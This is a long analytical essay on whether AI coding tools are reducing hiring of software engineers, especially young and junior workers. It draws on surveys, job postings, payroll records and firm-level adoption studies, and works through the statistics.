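In June 2025, 18 percent of LeadDev's respondents said their organisation measured the impact of AI tools on engineering, 31 percent said it did not, 40 percent were still exploring how to, and 11 percent did not know. Even at organisations with more than 1,000 engineers, only a third measured it. In LeadDev's 2026 report, 31 percent of respondents measured productivity gains. Wide use of AI grew faster, from 31 to 70 percent. Even if every organisation that measured results also used AI widely, the share using it widely without measuring results rose from 13 percent (31 minus 18) to 39 percent (70 minus 31).

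In LeadDev's April 2026 survey, 63 percent of respondents used employee feedback to assess AI's impact on productivity, but only 31 percent tracked development time per feature, and 22 percent tracked how often changes failed or had to be undone. A firm can't work out how many engineers it needs from any of these measures. Even if a manager knows that a feature now takes six days instead of eight, whether the team should shrink depends on how many more features the firm wants.

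In Texas, 17.7 percent of firms using AI did not know whether it had made employees more productive, but only 7.9 percent did not know how it had affected their need for workers. At least 9.8 percent of the firms therefore gave a definite answer about employment without knowing whether AI had raised productivity. Some of the firms that answered "no impact" probably did not know how AI had affected their need for workers.

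### More code but not much more finished software

Even a firm that measures AI's effect on coding can draw the wrong conclusion about staffing. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined public activity with Microsoft's internal records to identify when each developer first used an AI tool. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, because a developer from the same year who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately.

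Developers who used all the tools available by 2026 produced 17.3 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of changes). But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases (packaged versions of software for others to use).

The explanation Demirer and colleagues propose is that people still have to review the code, combine it and decide when to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's time. To see what that implies, write X for the code arriving at a stage, H for the human effort there and Y for what comes out. If both matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

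Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3).

Starting from X = H = 1, doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 percent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 percent. (The equal weights are an assumption chosen to keep the example simple.)

A manager who judged by commits might think that 36 engineers could now do the work of 100, since 100 divided by 2.8 is about 36. A manager who judged by releases would put the number at 77. Needing only 77 engineers would still be a large change in staffing if the firm wants no more software than before, so bottlenecks can explain why AI has a smaller effect on hiring, but not why it would have none.

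The study is a limited guide to staffing because it leaves out most software that companies build for internal use, and because a release can be anything from a small fix to a new product. Demirer and colleagues also tracked four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps generally rose but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps therefore did not attract extra use that might pay for more staff. Reviewing could also become less of a bottleneck if AI takes over more of it.

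### Tools change faster than staffing plans

An assessment of AI's effect goes out of date quickly. In the same study, tools that complete code as a developer types raised commits by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. All three kinds of tool arrived within about four years. METR's estimate of the length of task an agent can complete rose about fivefold in less than a year. A firm that sets its staffing plan once a year might base it on the previous year's tests of a tool, when its engineers are already using a much more capable one.

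Rapid change may explain why employers have become less certain even as they have gained experience with AI. The consulting firm Oliver Wyman found that 53 percent of chief executives thought it too early to assess the return on their AI investment, up from 41 percent a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*. The question was about financial returns, not hiring, and higher spending or expectations could also explain the rise. But the engineers Refactoring surveyed named the lack of best practices and the volatility of tools as their teams' biggest challenges in adopting AI.

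### How long one firm would need to detect a change

Even a firm with good records may be unable to detect a moderate fall in hiring, because hiring varies by chance. Suppose a firm hires an average of 55 technical staff a quarter, close to the average in Raymond and Dillon's sample. If hires behave like random counts, their variance equals their mean, and a typical quarter differs from the average by about seven hires. A 10 percent fall would lower the average by 5.5 hires, which is less than that chance variation.

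The firm can compare its average over n quarters before adopting AI with its average over n quarters afterwards. The standard error of the difference is √((55 + 49.5)/n). At the usual 5 percent level, a difference stands out if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so a fall of 5.5 requires

n = 1.96² × (55 + 49.5) / 5.5² ≈ 13.

That is more than three years on each side. A 29 percent fall, which lowers the average by about 16 hires, is much easier to detect. The same formula gives 1.4 quarters, so two quarters on each side are enough.

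These are minimums. With 13 quarters on each side, a true 10 percent fall has about an even chance of passing the test, because the observed fall will be smaller than the true one about half the time. Raising that chance to four in five takes about 27 quarters on each side. Real hiring also varies more than random counts, since firms recruit whole teams at once and freeze hiring near the end of a budget year. If this firm always hired in groups of four, the variance would be four times as large, and the minimums would rise to about 53 quarters for a 10 percent fall and six for a 29 percent fall.

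By the end of March 2026, a firm that began using GitHub Copilot at the start of 2023 had completed thirteen quarters, but its engineers had probably moved on to other tools. In the survey LeadDev began that week, 64 percent of respondents personally used coding agents that can edit several files and run tests. A firm that has used AI heavily for two years without a visible drop in hiring can probably rule out a fall of 29 percent, but not one of 10 percent. Researchers can detect smaller changes by pooling many firms, because 100 firms of this size provide as much data in one quarter as one does in 25 years.

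### Forecasts and outcomes

Managers who do not yet see an effect often predict one. In McKinsey's survey of June and July 2025, 32 percent of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to shrink their workforce over the next year. In May and June 2026, 14 percent said it had done so. Both figures also appear in McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*.

The two samples, of 1,753 and 1,521 people, overlap only partly, but Tinkoff and colleagues judged them similar enough to compare. They report that the answers of the 552 people who completed both surveys fully reflected the overall pattern, but give no separate percentages. Unsure answers cannot explain the gap either. If AI had shrunk the workforce at every organisation whose respondent did not know, the share with reductions would have been 27 percent, still below the 32 percent forecast.

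The forecasts were therefore too high for headcount, though perhaps not for hiring. McKinsey's survey counted any decrease smaller than 3 percent as "little or no change". Raymond and Dillon calculate that a 7.6 percent cut in technical hiring lowers technical headcount by only about 2 percent after a year, so an executive whose firm had made such a cut because of AI would correctly answer "little or no change". Only about an eighth of the 2026 respondents worked in technology.

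LeadDev's engineering leaders made more accurate forecasts. In March 2025, 9 percent expected AI to reduce headcount that year, and in spring 2026, 8 percent of a new sample said that it had. So the 35 percent who had been unsure do not seem to have gone on to make many cuts because of AI, unless managers still could not recognise AI's part in them a year later. For 2026, 21 percent of LeadDev's respondents expected a reduction, and 39 percent of McKinsey's respondents expected one over the year to mid-2027.

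In surveys of Israeli technology companies, a larger share reported reducing hiring because of AI than had earlier planned to. In December 2025, about 5 percent planned to reduce hiring because of AI, and 3 percent said they already had. In June 2026, about 10 percent said they had, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *High-Tech Employment Survey* (2026). The June survey covered 289 companies, so 10 percent is only about 28 of them. The Authority also warns that the question wording and the respondents differed between the surveys, so the comparison indicates only a trend. One sentence in the English summary describes the 10 percent as "recruiting new employees" because of AI, but the detailed results show that these companies had reduced hiring.

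### Posts that never open

The Israeli result fits the main objection to waiting for more evidence, which is that the change may already be happening where firms do not look for it. Redundancies and cancelled vacancies leave records, but if a manager uses AI to handle a growing workload and never asks for another engineer, there is no vacancy to record. For example, the firm with 1,000 engineers that hires 144 a year to replace leavers would have hired about 194 without AI, because it would also have grown by 50. With AI, it stays at 1,000 and dismisses nobody. Its executives can truthfully report no change in the workforce, even though it has hired 26 percent fewer people than it would have without AI.

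Interviews by the AI company Anthropic at 58 of its large American customers suggest that AI often reduces hiring without causing layoffs. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the companies that were hiring less planned to handle future growth with their existing staff, and about a third left posts empty after people resigned. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that AI's effects were concentrated in hiring pipelines and among the youngest workers in exposed occupations, and that large-scale job losses had not appeared in overall employment data.

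A firm can find it too early to judge AI's impact and still plan to hire more slowly because of it. An executive at another Texas wholesaler wrote to the Dallas Fed that the firm's use of AI was in its infancy and its impact "difficult to judge", but that the strategy was to raise productivity so that "we will not need to add staff as quickly" as the firm grew.

The two-thirds figure is not a good estimate for companies in general. Anthropic sells AI, its large customers use AI more than most firms do, and Neely calls the interviews "a signal rather than a census". The lack of records also makes the claims hard to check. A manager who says AI saved the firm from hiring ten people is comparing the team with a hypothetical one, and may be crediting AI for a reduction in hiring that slower sales would have forced anyway. The claim is easier to test if the firm had a written hiring plan. One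 company in the interviews cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent after an AI agent began checking documents against its approval rules. Staffing plans from before a firm adopted AI are therefore worth keeping, although sales forecasts, budgets and interest rates also change those plans.

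## Checking job postings and payroll records

Job advertisements and payroll records can show whether hiring fell, for which jobs and at what ages, without relying on managers' impressions. They cannot show how many people a firm would have hired without AI. American employers advertised more software developer jobs in mid-2026 than in early 2025, yet far fewer developers aged 22 to 25 were on company payrolls than when ChatGPT came out. Both can be true because the first finding covers vacancies at every level, while the second covers only young people in jobs.

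### What each source covers

| Source | What it counts | How soon the data arrive | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online job postings (Indeed, Lightcast) | Advertised vacancies, with titles and descriptions | Days or weeks | Jobs that never appear online; whether anyone got the job |
| Online career profiles | Job changes that people report themselves | Whenever people update their profiles | People with no profile or an old one |
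| Payroll records (ADP) | Employees paid each month, by age and occupation | About a month | Employers that use other payroll providers |
| Official survey of employers | Openings, hires and separations, by industry | One to two months | Workers' ages and occupations |
| Official surveys of households | Jobs people say they hold, by age and occupation | Weeks for the monthly survey, most of a year for the annual one | Reliable figures for small groups, such as young developers |
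| Government employment records | Hires and employment, by age and industry | Several quarters | Occupations |

These sources also define junior workers differently. Lightcast uses the wording of the advertisement, while payroll researchers use age. A 40-year-old who retrains and takes an entry-level programming job would count as junior in Lightcast's data but not in the payroll research.

### Developer postings have recovered

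Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that US postings for software developers had risen almost 15 percent since late February 2025, while postings for all jobs had fallen 7 percent. Anthropic introduced its coding agent, Claude Code, in the same month. The Hiring Lab calls this "a coincidence that cannot be ignored", though it adds that correlation does not imply causation.

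Developer postings shrank for years while AI tools were much weaker, then grew after the arrival of agents that could do whole tasks. This is some evidence against the idea that AI simply replaces developers, since postings should then have fallen fastest once the agents arrived. But postings might have grown even more without AI, and a 15 percent rise after a long contraction may leave them far below their peak. If postings had halved, for example, a 15 percent rise would bring them back to only 57.5 percent of their peak.

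Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase in developer postings between May 2025 and May 2026. This figure does not show whether junior postings rose or fell. For every 100 additional postings, 71 were senior. The other 29 could reflect 20 more mid-level jobs and nine more junior ones, or 40 more mid-level jobs and 11 fewer junior ones. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37 percent of the increase. Some of these were presumably senior roles too, so the two percentages overlap.

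Earlier research on postings by seniority is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite two studies that found especially large falls in entry-level postings, and one that found that junior and senior postings in the most exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (September 2026), Dodini and Smith of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas analysed millions of online postings and concluded that generative AI was reshaping the demand for labour in Texas. Two-thirds of the firms in the bank's May 2026 survey used AI, up from 40 percent two years earlier, but only about a tenth of those users said it had reduced their need for workers. The two results are compatible, since a firm can change what it advertises before its managers notice any effect on staffing. However, the postings analysis covers only one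 state and is not specific to technology firms.

### Why more postings need not mean more hires

The number of people hired through advertisements equals the number of postings multiplied by the average number of hires per posting. If postings rise 15 percent, a 13 percent fall in hires per posting cancels the increase.

AI itself may lower the number of hires per posting. A manager can now produce a job description in minutes instead of an afternoon, so advertising a job the firm may never fill takes almost no effort. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* cites research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them. A shift towards senior roles could also increase the number of live advertisements, if experienced specialists take longer to find. Employers may also advertise the same job again after a failed search, or start advertising jobs they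 used to fill through personal contacts.

Job postings are therefore better evidence of what employers are looking for than of how many people they hire, though the recovery in developer postings may still be real.

### How employers rewrite junior and senior jobs

Postings have a clear advantage over payrolls because they describe the work. Lightcast, a labour-market data company, gathers job advertisements from more than 220,000 websites. Wang and colleagues took the 188 million it collected in the United States between January 2021 and June 2025 and sampled 5 percent from each combination of occupation, industry and seniority. They count a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes without a loss of quality. An exposed task counts fully if an ordinary AI tool is enough and half if it would need extra software. Each advertisement's exposure score, between 0 and 1, is the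 average over its tasks, with more weight on those that need specialised skills.

To separate changes in the mix of jobs from changes in the tasks within them, the researchers write *w* for a job type's share of postings and *E* for its exposure, with 0 marking the year 2021 and 1 a later quarter. Summed over all job types, the change in average exposure is

Σ(w₁ − w₀)E₀ + Σw₀(E₁ − E₀) + Σ(w₁ − w₀)(E₁ − E₀).

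The first term is the effect of a different mix of jobs, the second is the effect of different tasks within the same jobs, and the third arises when a job type's share and its tasks change together.

Suppose half of all junior postings are for programmers, with an exposure of 0.6, and half are for field technicians, with an exposure of 0.2. Average exposure is 0.40. Later, programmers make up 40 percent of postings and their exposure has dropped to 0.5, so the average falls to 0.32. The change in mix contributes −0.04 and the change in programmers' tasks contributes −0.05. The third term is +0.01, because the tasks changed in a job that had become less common.

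The table shows each term's share of the movement in exposure from the third quarter of 2023 onwards. The shares are based on the size of each movement, regardless of direction.

| Postings | Mix of jobs (%) | Tasks within jobs (%) | Both changing together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 60 | 18 | 22 |
| Intermediate | 48 | 45 | 7 |
| Senior | 71 | 24 | 5 |

Employers mainly changed which jobs they advertised, for both senior and junior staff. For junior staff, these changes often coincided with changes in the jobs' tasks. Employers advertised more of the junior jobs whose tasks were becoming less exposed to AI, and fewer of those whose tasks were becoming more exposed. For example, a software company might recruit more junior support engineers while asking them to spend less time writing scripts and more time with customers.

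The changes were small. Average exposure in junior postings fell from 0.435 before the spread of ChatGPT to 0.419 afterwards, and in senior postings it fell from 0.595 to 0.571. For a junior job with ten equally important tasks, the drop amounts to about a sixth of one task.

AI also cannot explain the start of the shift in senior hiring. The mix of senior jobs began moving away from work exposed to AI in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT came out in late November. The changes in tasks are easier to link to AI, since they became pronounced only after the middle of 2023, when companies could buy business versions of the tools. They also persist when Wang and colleagues compare postings only within the same sector.

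The study provides little evidence about the number of junior jobs, because every figure in it is a share or an average. Lightcast labels a posting junior or senior only if the wording makes this clear, and calls everything else intermediate. As a result, 87 percent of the sample is intermediate and only 7 percent is junior. An advertisement for a "software engineer" that a graduate could apply for would usually count as intermediate.

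### Career profiles at large technology companies

Online career profiles show hiring at technology firms more directly because they name the employer. The venture-capital firm SignalFire uses them to track who joins which company. According to its 2026 report, entry-level hiring at 12 large technology companies was about 65 percent lower than in 2019, while engineering hiring was only 11 percent lower.

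Together, these figures suggest that experienced engineers fared much better than newcomers. For example, if 25 of every 100 engineers hired in 2019 were entry-level, a 65 percent drop in entry-level hires would leave about nine. If total engineering hires fell from 100 to 89, about 80 of those would be experienced engineers, compared with 75 in 2019. The 25 is an assumption, and entry-level hiring may have fallen at a different rate in engineering than in other departments.

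The 65 percent fall is a poor measure of AI's effect because it is measured from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Those years included a pandemic, a hiring boom and the start of a slump. Any part of the fall that happened before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had some other cause. SignalFire also invests in technology companies, so it has a financial interest in the industry it is describing, and 12 large employers may not resemble the rest of that industry.

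Profiles are also a weak source on recent hiring, because a new employee appears in the data only after adding the job to a profile. If many people wait six months to do so, hiring over the last six months will always look lower than it was. Graduates in their first job may have no profile.

### Young workers on the payroll

Payroll records avoid that problem, because a person appears in them as soon as an employer pays a salary. ADP runs payrolls for American firms that together have more than 26 million employees. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* uses a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms that stayed in the records from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compares how employment in each group has changed since November 2022.

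Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened*, combine these changes into a single figure:

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81.

Employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as employment in less exposed jobs. It did not fall by 19 percent. The 16 percent figure in the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The shortfall measured the new way was 15 percent in July 2025 and 19 percent in June 2026.

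The shortfall also doesn't measure how many jobs were lost. Of every 100 employees aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed groups and 43 were in the others. By June 2026, for every 100 at the start, there were 51 and 47. Growth of 10 percent, roughly that of the less exposed groups, would have raised the 57 to about 63, so by that standard 12 jobs are missing. But if five of the people in less exposed jobs had taken exposed ones instead, employment in both would have fallen by about 2 percent and there would be no shortfall. The data are therefore consistent with either a loss of 12 jobs per 100 young workers or five people ending up in a different occupation.

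Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and about 6 percent in the whole sample, so the payroll data show no sign of mass job losses.

Software developers are in the most exposed fifth. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the main charts every month, reports "large declines" in employment for developers aged 22 to 25 since November 2022, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for the rest. Changes in pay are harder to explain by a fall in demand alone. After ChatGPT's release, base pay grew somewhat faster for the youngest developers than for older ones, though the difference later narrowed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* offers two possible reasons. Firms may have cut back mainly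 on lower-paid junior engineers, which would raise the average pay of those who remain, or fewer young people may have been available for these jobs.

#### Fewer hires, not more departures

The gap between exposed and less exposed young workers comes from hiring. A hire is someone who appears on a firm's payroll but was not there the month before, and a separation is someone who disappears from it. The rate for each is the year's total divided by headcount at the start of that year. Among young workers, separation rates fell after 2022 by at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, while a gap opened in hiring rates. If firms had been dismissing young staff because of AI, separation rates in exposed jobs should have risen relative to those in less exposed jobs.

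A general hiring slowdown could produce part of this pattern without AI. Exposed jobs are more likely to require a degree, so more workers in them start at 22 or later, while many workers in less exposed jobs started at 18 and already have a job by 22. If every employer stopped hiring for a year, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds would therefore drop more in exposed occupations. The researchers reply that they find a similar gap in occupations that do not require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21, where this difference in starting age matters less.

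#### The result without technology firms

The researchers also tested whether the technology industry's slump explains the result. In the full sample, young people's employment grew 19.3 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Without computer occupations, the difference was 19.0 points, and without firms in information or computer systems design, it was 16.6 points.

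This is good evidence against explanations that apply only to technology firms, such as their over-hiring during the pandemic, but it is not an estimate of what happened at those firms. The information sector, which includes software publishers and many internet companies, supplies only 3.4 percent of the payroll records, and the main sample excludes start-ups founded after January 2021. Still, young workers in exposed jobs also lost ground outside technology firms, so those firms would be unusual if their own young workers in such jobs had not.

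#### Delegating work to AI or working with it

The kind of AI use matters as well as the amount. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* uses Anthropic's data on conversations with its model Claude to separate automation from complementary use. Automation means handing the model a task or pasting in an error message for it to fix, and complementary use means asking for an explanation or improving a draft with the model. Across occupations, an increase of one standard deviation in automation was associated with a fall of about 10 percent in employment for workers aged 22 to 25, and with almost no change for those over 40. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young people's employment.

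This pattern is among the better reasons to suspect AI, because a hiring slump with another cause would not obviously fall mainly on occupations where people delegate work to a chatbot. But the classification is based on how people use one company's product, and the main results rely on a version released in March 2025, more than two years into the period it is used to explain.

### Objections to the payroll findings

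#### The decline began before ChatGPT

Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, because office workers kept their jobs in the pandemic while many others did not. It began falling later in 2020 and has since dropped by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that decline only reversed the pandemic gain, and relative employment was roughly back to its 2018–19 level by November 2022.

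Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that a correction should have ended once exposed occupations returned to normal. Instead, the decline continued for more than three years, even after interest rates had peaked, and took those occupations about 17 points below their earlier position. This is a fair reply to the claim that the whole decline is a correction, but it does not show that a new cause took over in late 2022. The fall averaged about 0.45 points a month from mid-2020 to November 2022 and about 0.40 afterwards, so it did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. Some other lasting change that began in the pandemic, such as remote work or disrupted schooling, could also fit a steady decline.

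Before this revision, a February 2026 update from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that, with the broadest set of controls, the declines became statistically significant only in 2024. The researchers concluded that factors other than AI probably drove the earlier declines. The 2024 timing fits the spread of AI at work better than a drop in late 2022 would, but the update also means that AI probably accounts for less than the full 19 percent.

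#### Education explains up to half of the gap, or more

Jobs more exposed to AI tend to be graduate jobs, and the market for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. When the researchers account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from about 18 points to 9 in their main regression sample, which follows firms from 2018. The 95 percent confidence interval is then roughly −20 to +1, which includes both the original estimate and no effect. In the sample that starts in 2021, the difference shrinks from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant.

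Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. Whether the smaller figure, which adjusts for education, is better depends on why education matters. If pandemic schooling left new graduates less prepared, the adjusted figure is better because the larger one includes an effect of schooling. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, education is part of how AI affects hiring, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

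In occupations where at least 70 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, and by about as much in jobs less exposed to AI as in more exposed ones. For developers, this favours the lower end of the range, but only weakly, because few graduate occupations have low exposure. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has more than 35 percent graduates.

#### National surveys show a smaller gap

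If the divergence in the ADP sample extends to the whole economy, it should also appear in the American Community Survey, a large annual survey of households. In that survey, young people's employment grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, with a confidence interval from −5.5 to +1.1. The gap in the ADP sample over the same period was 13.2 points.

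Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration, where exposed jobs did relatively well in the survey. In professional services, information and finance, the sectors closest to technology, the gap is nearly the same in both sources, at 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. The Census Bureau's revised population weights may explain part of the remaining difference, since counting respondents without weights roughly doubles the survey's overall gap, to 4.7 points.

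For readers interested in technology firms, the close match in that group of sectors matters more than the mismatch elsewhere. But the estimate for the group has a wide confidence interval, from 7 to 35 points, and the group also includes lawyers, bankers and accountants. The national figures are a stronger reason not to apply the 19 percent to the whole economy. If young people left firms in the ADP sample for firms outside it, the payroll data would show a job loss that had not occurred in the economy as a whole.

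#### The gap is smaller within firms

Companies with falling sales may cut all their hiring, and they may happen to employ many young people in exposed jobs. To allow for this, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* compares more and less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month. By June 2026, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs had fallen about 7 percent relative to the least exposed fifth. In the second most exposed fifth, the relative fall was larger, at about 11 percent.

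These estimates are sensitive to how the researchers prepare the data. Their August 2025 version reported a fall of about 11 percent for the most exposed fifth. Applying the same rules about which firms to include to the current data gives a fall of about 5 percent, which is not statistically significant. The comparison may miss some effects of AI. If a software company uses AI to cut hiring in every role, the method treats the cut as a firm-wide shock and removes it from the estimate. The method also has little to compare at a company with hardly any young staff in less exposed jobs.

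Remote work is a rival explanation, but findings from two data sources disagree about it. Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online profiles and job postings, and found that AI exposure no longer clearly predicted a lower share of juniors among new hires once they allowed for remote work. The payroll researchers followed the same method as closely as they could, but found that the link with AI became stronger and the link with remote work faded. The profile data define juniors by role and the payroll data by age, which may explain some of the conflict. Until someone resolves it, neither result is enough to confirm remote work as an explanation or rule it out.

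### Government records on young workers

The payroll study's sample depends on which firms use ADP. Government records that link employers to their employees cover much more of the economy, but they arrive later and do not identify occupations. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker therefore measures exposure by industry and state. A young recruiter at a software company counts as working in an exposed industry, while a young developer at a hospital may not. These records therefore come closer to measuring employment at technology firms than the ADP comparisons do.

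Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of these industry-and-state groups fell by 12 percent, after statistical adjustment, in the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. It stayed stable in less exposed industries. Tucker found the same association in most sectors of the economy. Lower hiring was the main cause of the decline, as it was in the payroll data, which come from an independent set of records.

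They agree less on the timing. Tucker finds that hires dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, whereas the payroll update dates the first clear effect to 2024. An immediate drop is hard to attribute to AI doing junior employees' work, since few companies could have reorganised around a chatbot within months. Employers may have hired less because they expected AI to change their needs, or something else may have changed at about the same time. Tucker also finds some evidence that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic, and estimates that interest-rate shocks could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in employment.

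Total employment in exposed industries can look quite different. In Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*, a co-author describes a study that compared each local industry with the same industry in other states. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, output was about 7 percent higher and employment about 4 percent higher. That result does not contradict Tucker's, because it covers workers of all ages and an industry can grow while hiring fewer people in their early twenties.

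### How developer jobs can grow while junior hiring falls

Total employment can stay the same even when employment among young workers falls, because they are a small share of the workforce. In November 2022, people aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of employment in the payroll sample, or 74 in a workforce of 1,000. If their number fell by a fifth, about 15 jobs would disappear, and growth of 1.6 percent among everyone else would be enough to replace them.

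Total hiring can rise while junior hiring falls. Imagine that employers hire 1,000 developers one year, including 200 juniors, and 1,150 in a later year, including 160 juniors. Total hiring is up 15 percent and junior hiring is down 20 percent, because hiring of experienced developers has risen from 800 to 990. A headline reporting either figure would be accurate, and a graduate and a senior engineer would have good reason to describe the market differently.

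Job postings can exaggerate this kind of recovery. When a company hires a senior developer from a competitor, the competitor may advertise the vacated job and fill it from a third company, which then has its own vacancy. The chain ends when an employer hires someone new to the profession or out of work, or leaves the job empty. One new senior position can therefore lead to several postings and hires while adding at most one job. If employers become less willing to hire graduates, these chains may grow longer, and senior postings would rise without an increase in the number of developers.

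AI could cause a shift from junior to senior hiring if experienced engineers use agents for work they used to delegate. But a firm coming out of a slump might make the same shift without AI, because layoffs elsewhere have left it with plenty of experienced applicants.

Comparing similar firms would help separate the two explanations, because if AI is responsible, junior hiring should fall more at firms that use it heavily than at those that do not. The payroll data allow only a rough test, because ADP removes the names of firms. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states with the most Claude use relative to the labour force, and fell least in the states with the least use. We would expect this if AI were responsible, but states with heavy AI use differ in many other ways, and a state's average does not show which employers had adopted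 the tools.

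## Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not

Exposure scores describe occupations, so they cannot show whether hiring fell more at firms that use AI. That comparison requires data on which firms have adopted it, and in October 2025 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab still listed such data among the main gaps in the research.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found in Danish records that early-career employment in exposed occupations had declined, as it had in the American payroll data. But the workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not account for the decline.

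Most studies of this kind use difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change over the same period. If adopters' headcount grows by 12 percent and non-adopters' by 8 percent, the estimated effect of AI is 4 percentage points. The estimate is correct only if both groups would have grown equally without AI. If adopters were already growing 4 points faster every year, AI has had no effect.

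### How to tell which firms use AI

Spending records give the date and size of a purchase. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, used payments made through Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills. They count a firm as an adopter if it spends at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, and they date adoption from the first of those months. About 26 percent of the 21,559 American firms in their sample qualify. Payment records leave out free tools, and $100 a month buys only a handful of licences.

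Job adverts identify a narrower group of adopters than surveys do. In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, a note from the US Federal Reserve, Liu and Webber (2026) count a firm as an adopter if it has previously advertised a job requiring AI or machine-learning skills. In 2025, 5.5 percent of firms had such an advert, while about 10 percent told the Census Bureau that they used AI. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger identify adopters by their adverts for people to build generative AI into the business. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that adverts reliably show which firms use general tools such as chatbots, because firms can use these without hiring a specialist.

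Surveys can measure AI use directly. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development. According to these workers, about 43 percent of employers encouraged chatbot use. Workers may misunderstand their employer's policy, but colleagues gave very similar answers.

Listed companies also discuss AI with investors. In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) used a language model to search about 340,000 earnings-call transcripts for statements that the company was deploying or investing in AI. They counted a company as an adopter once it had made such statements in two consecutive quarters. By the end of 2025, about 35 percent of listed companies and 75 percent of listed technology companies mentioned AI. Executives have reasons to mention AI even if their staff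 don't use it much, and many were describing AI products they sell.

### Growing firms buy AI first

Adopters in the Ramp data were growing faster than non-adopters before they adopted AI. Median headcount growth over the previous year was 8.9 percent at firms that went on to spend heavily on AI per employee, 5.4 percent at lighter spenders, and 1.6 percent at firms that never adopted. Raymond and Dillon found that firms that bought GitHub Copilot had also been hiring more people than non-buyers before the tool went on sale. A simple comparison with non-adopters therefore makes AI look better for employment than it is.

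Kharazian and colleagues instead compare adopters with firms that had not yet adopted AI but later did. The result depends on which control group is used. Over the two years after adoption, headcount at lighter spenders was 6.5 percent higher relative to firms that never adopted, but 0.6 percent lower relative to later adopters, a difference that is not statistically significant.

Later adopters are a better control group than firms that never adopt AI, but using them does not remove all the bias. About 34 percent of adopters had venture-capital backing, compared with 9.5 percent of firms that never adopted. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI software and hire people in the same months. If the later adopters have not yet raised their own money, growth paid for by investors will look like an effect of AI.

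Another approach is to compare each firm with its own past. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (2026), Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, economists at Denmark's central bank, used monthly wage records to follow firms that first used AI in 2023. They measured how far each firm's employment fell below its earlier path and compared adopters with non-adopters. The gap between the two groups was 6 percent after two years and 11 percent by late 2025. It came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less but did not lay off more people.

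This method can err in the opposite direction, because fast growth rarely lasts. Suppose adopters had been growing by 10 percent a year and non-adopters by 2 percent, and both then grow by 2 percent. After two years the adopters are 14 percent below their earlier trend and the non-adopters are still on theirs, even though AI had no effect. The Danish adopters' employment fell 25 percent below trend in exposed occupations and 7 percent below trend in others. That difference is harder to explain as an ordinary slowdown, though a slowdown could still produce it if the exposed occupations had been growing fastest.

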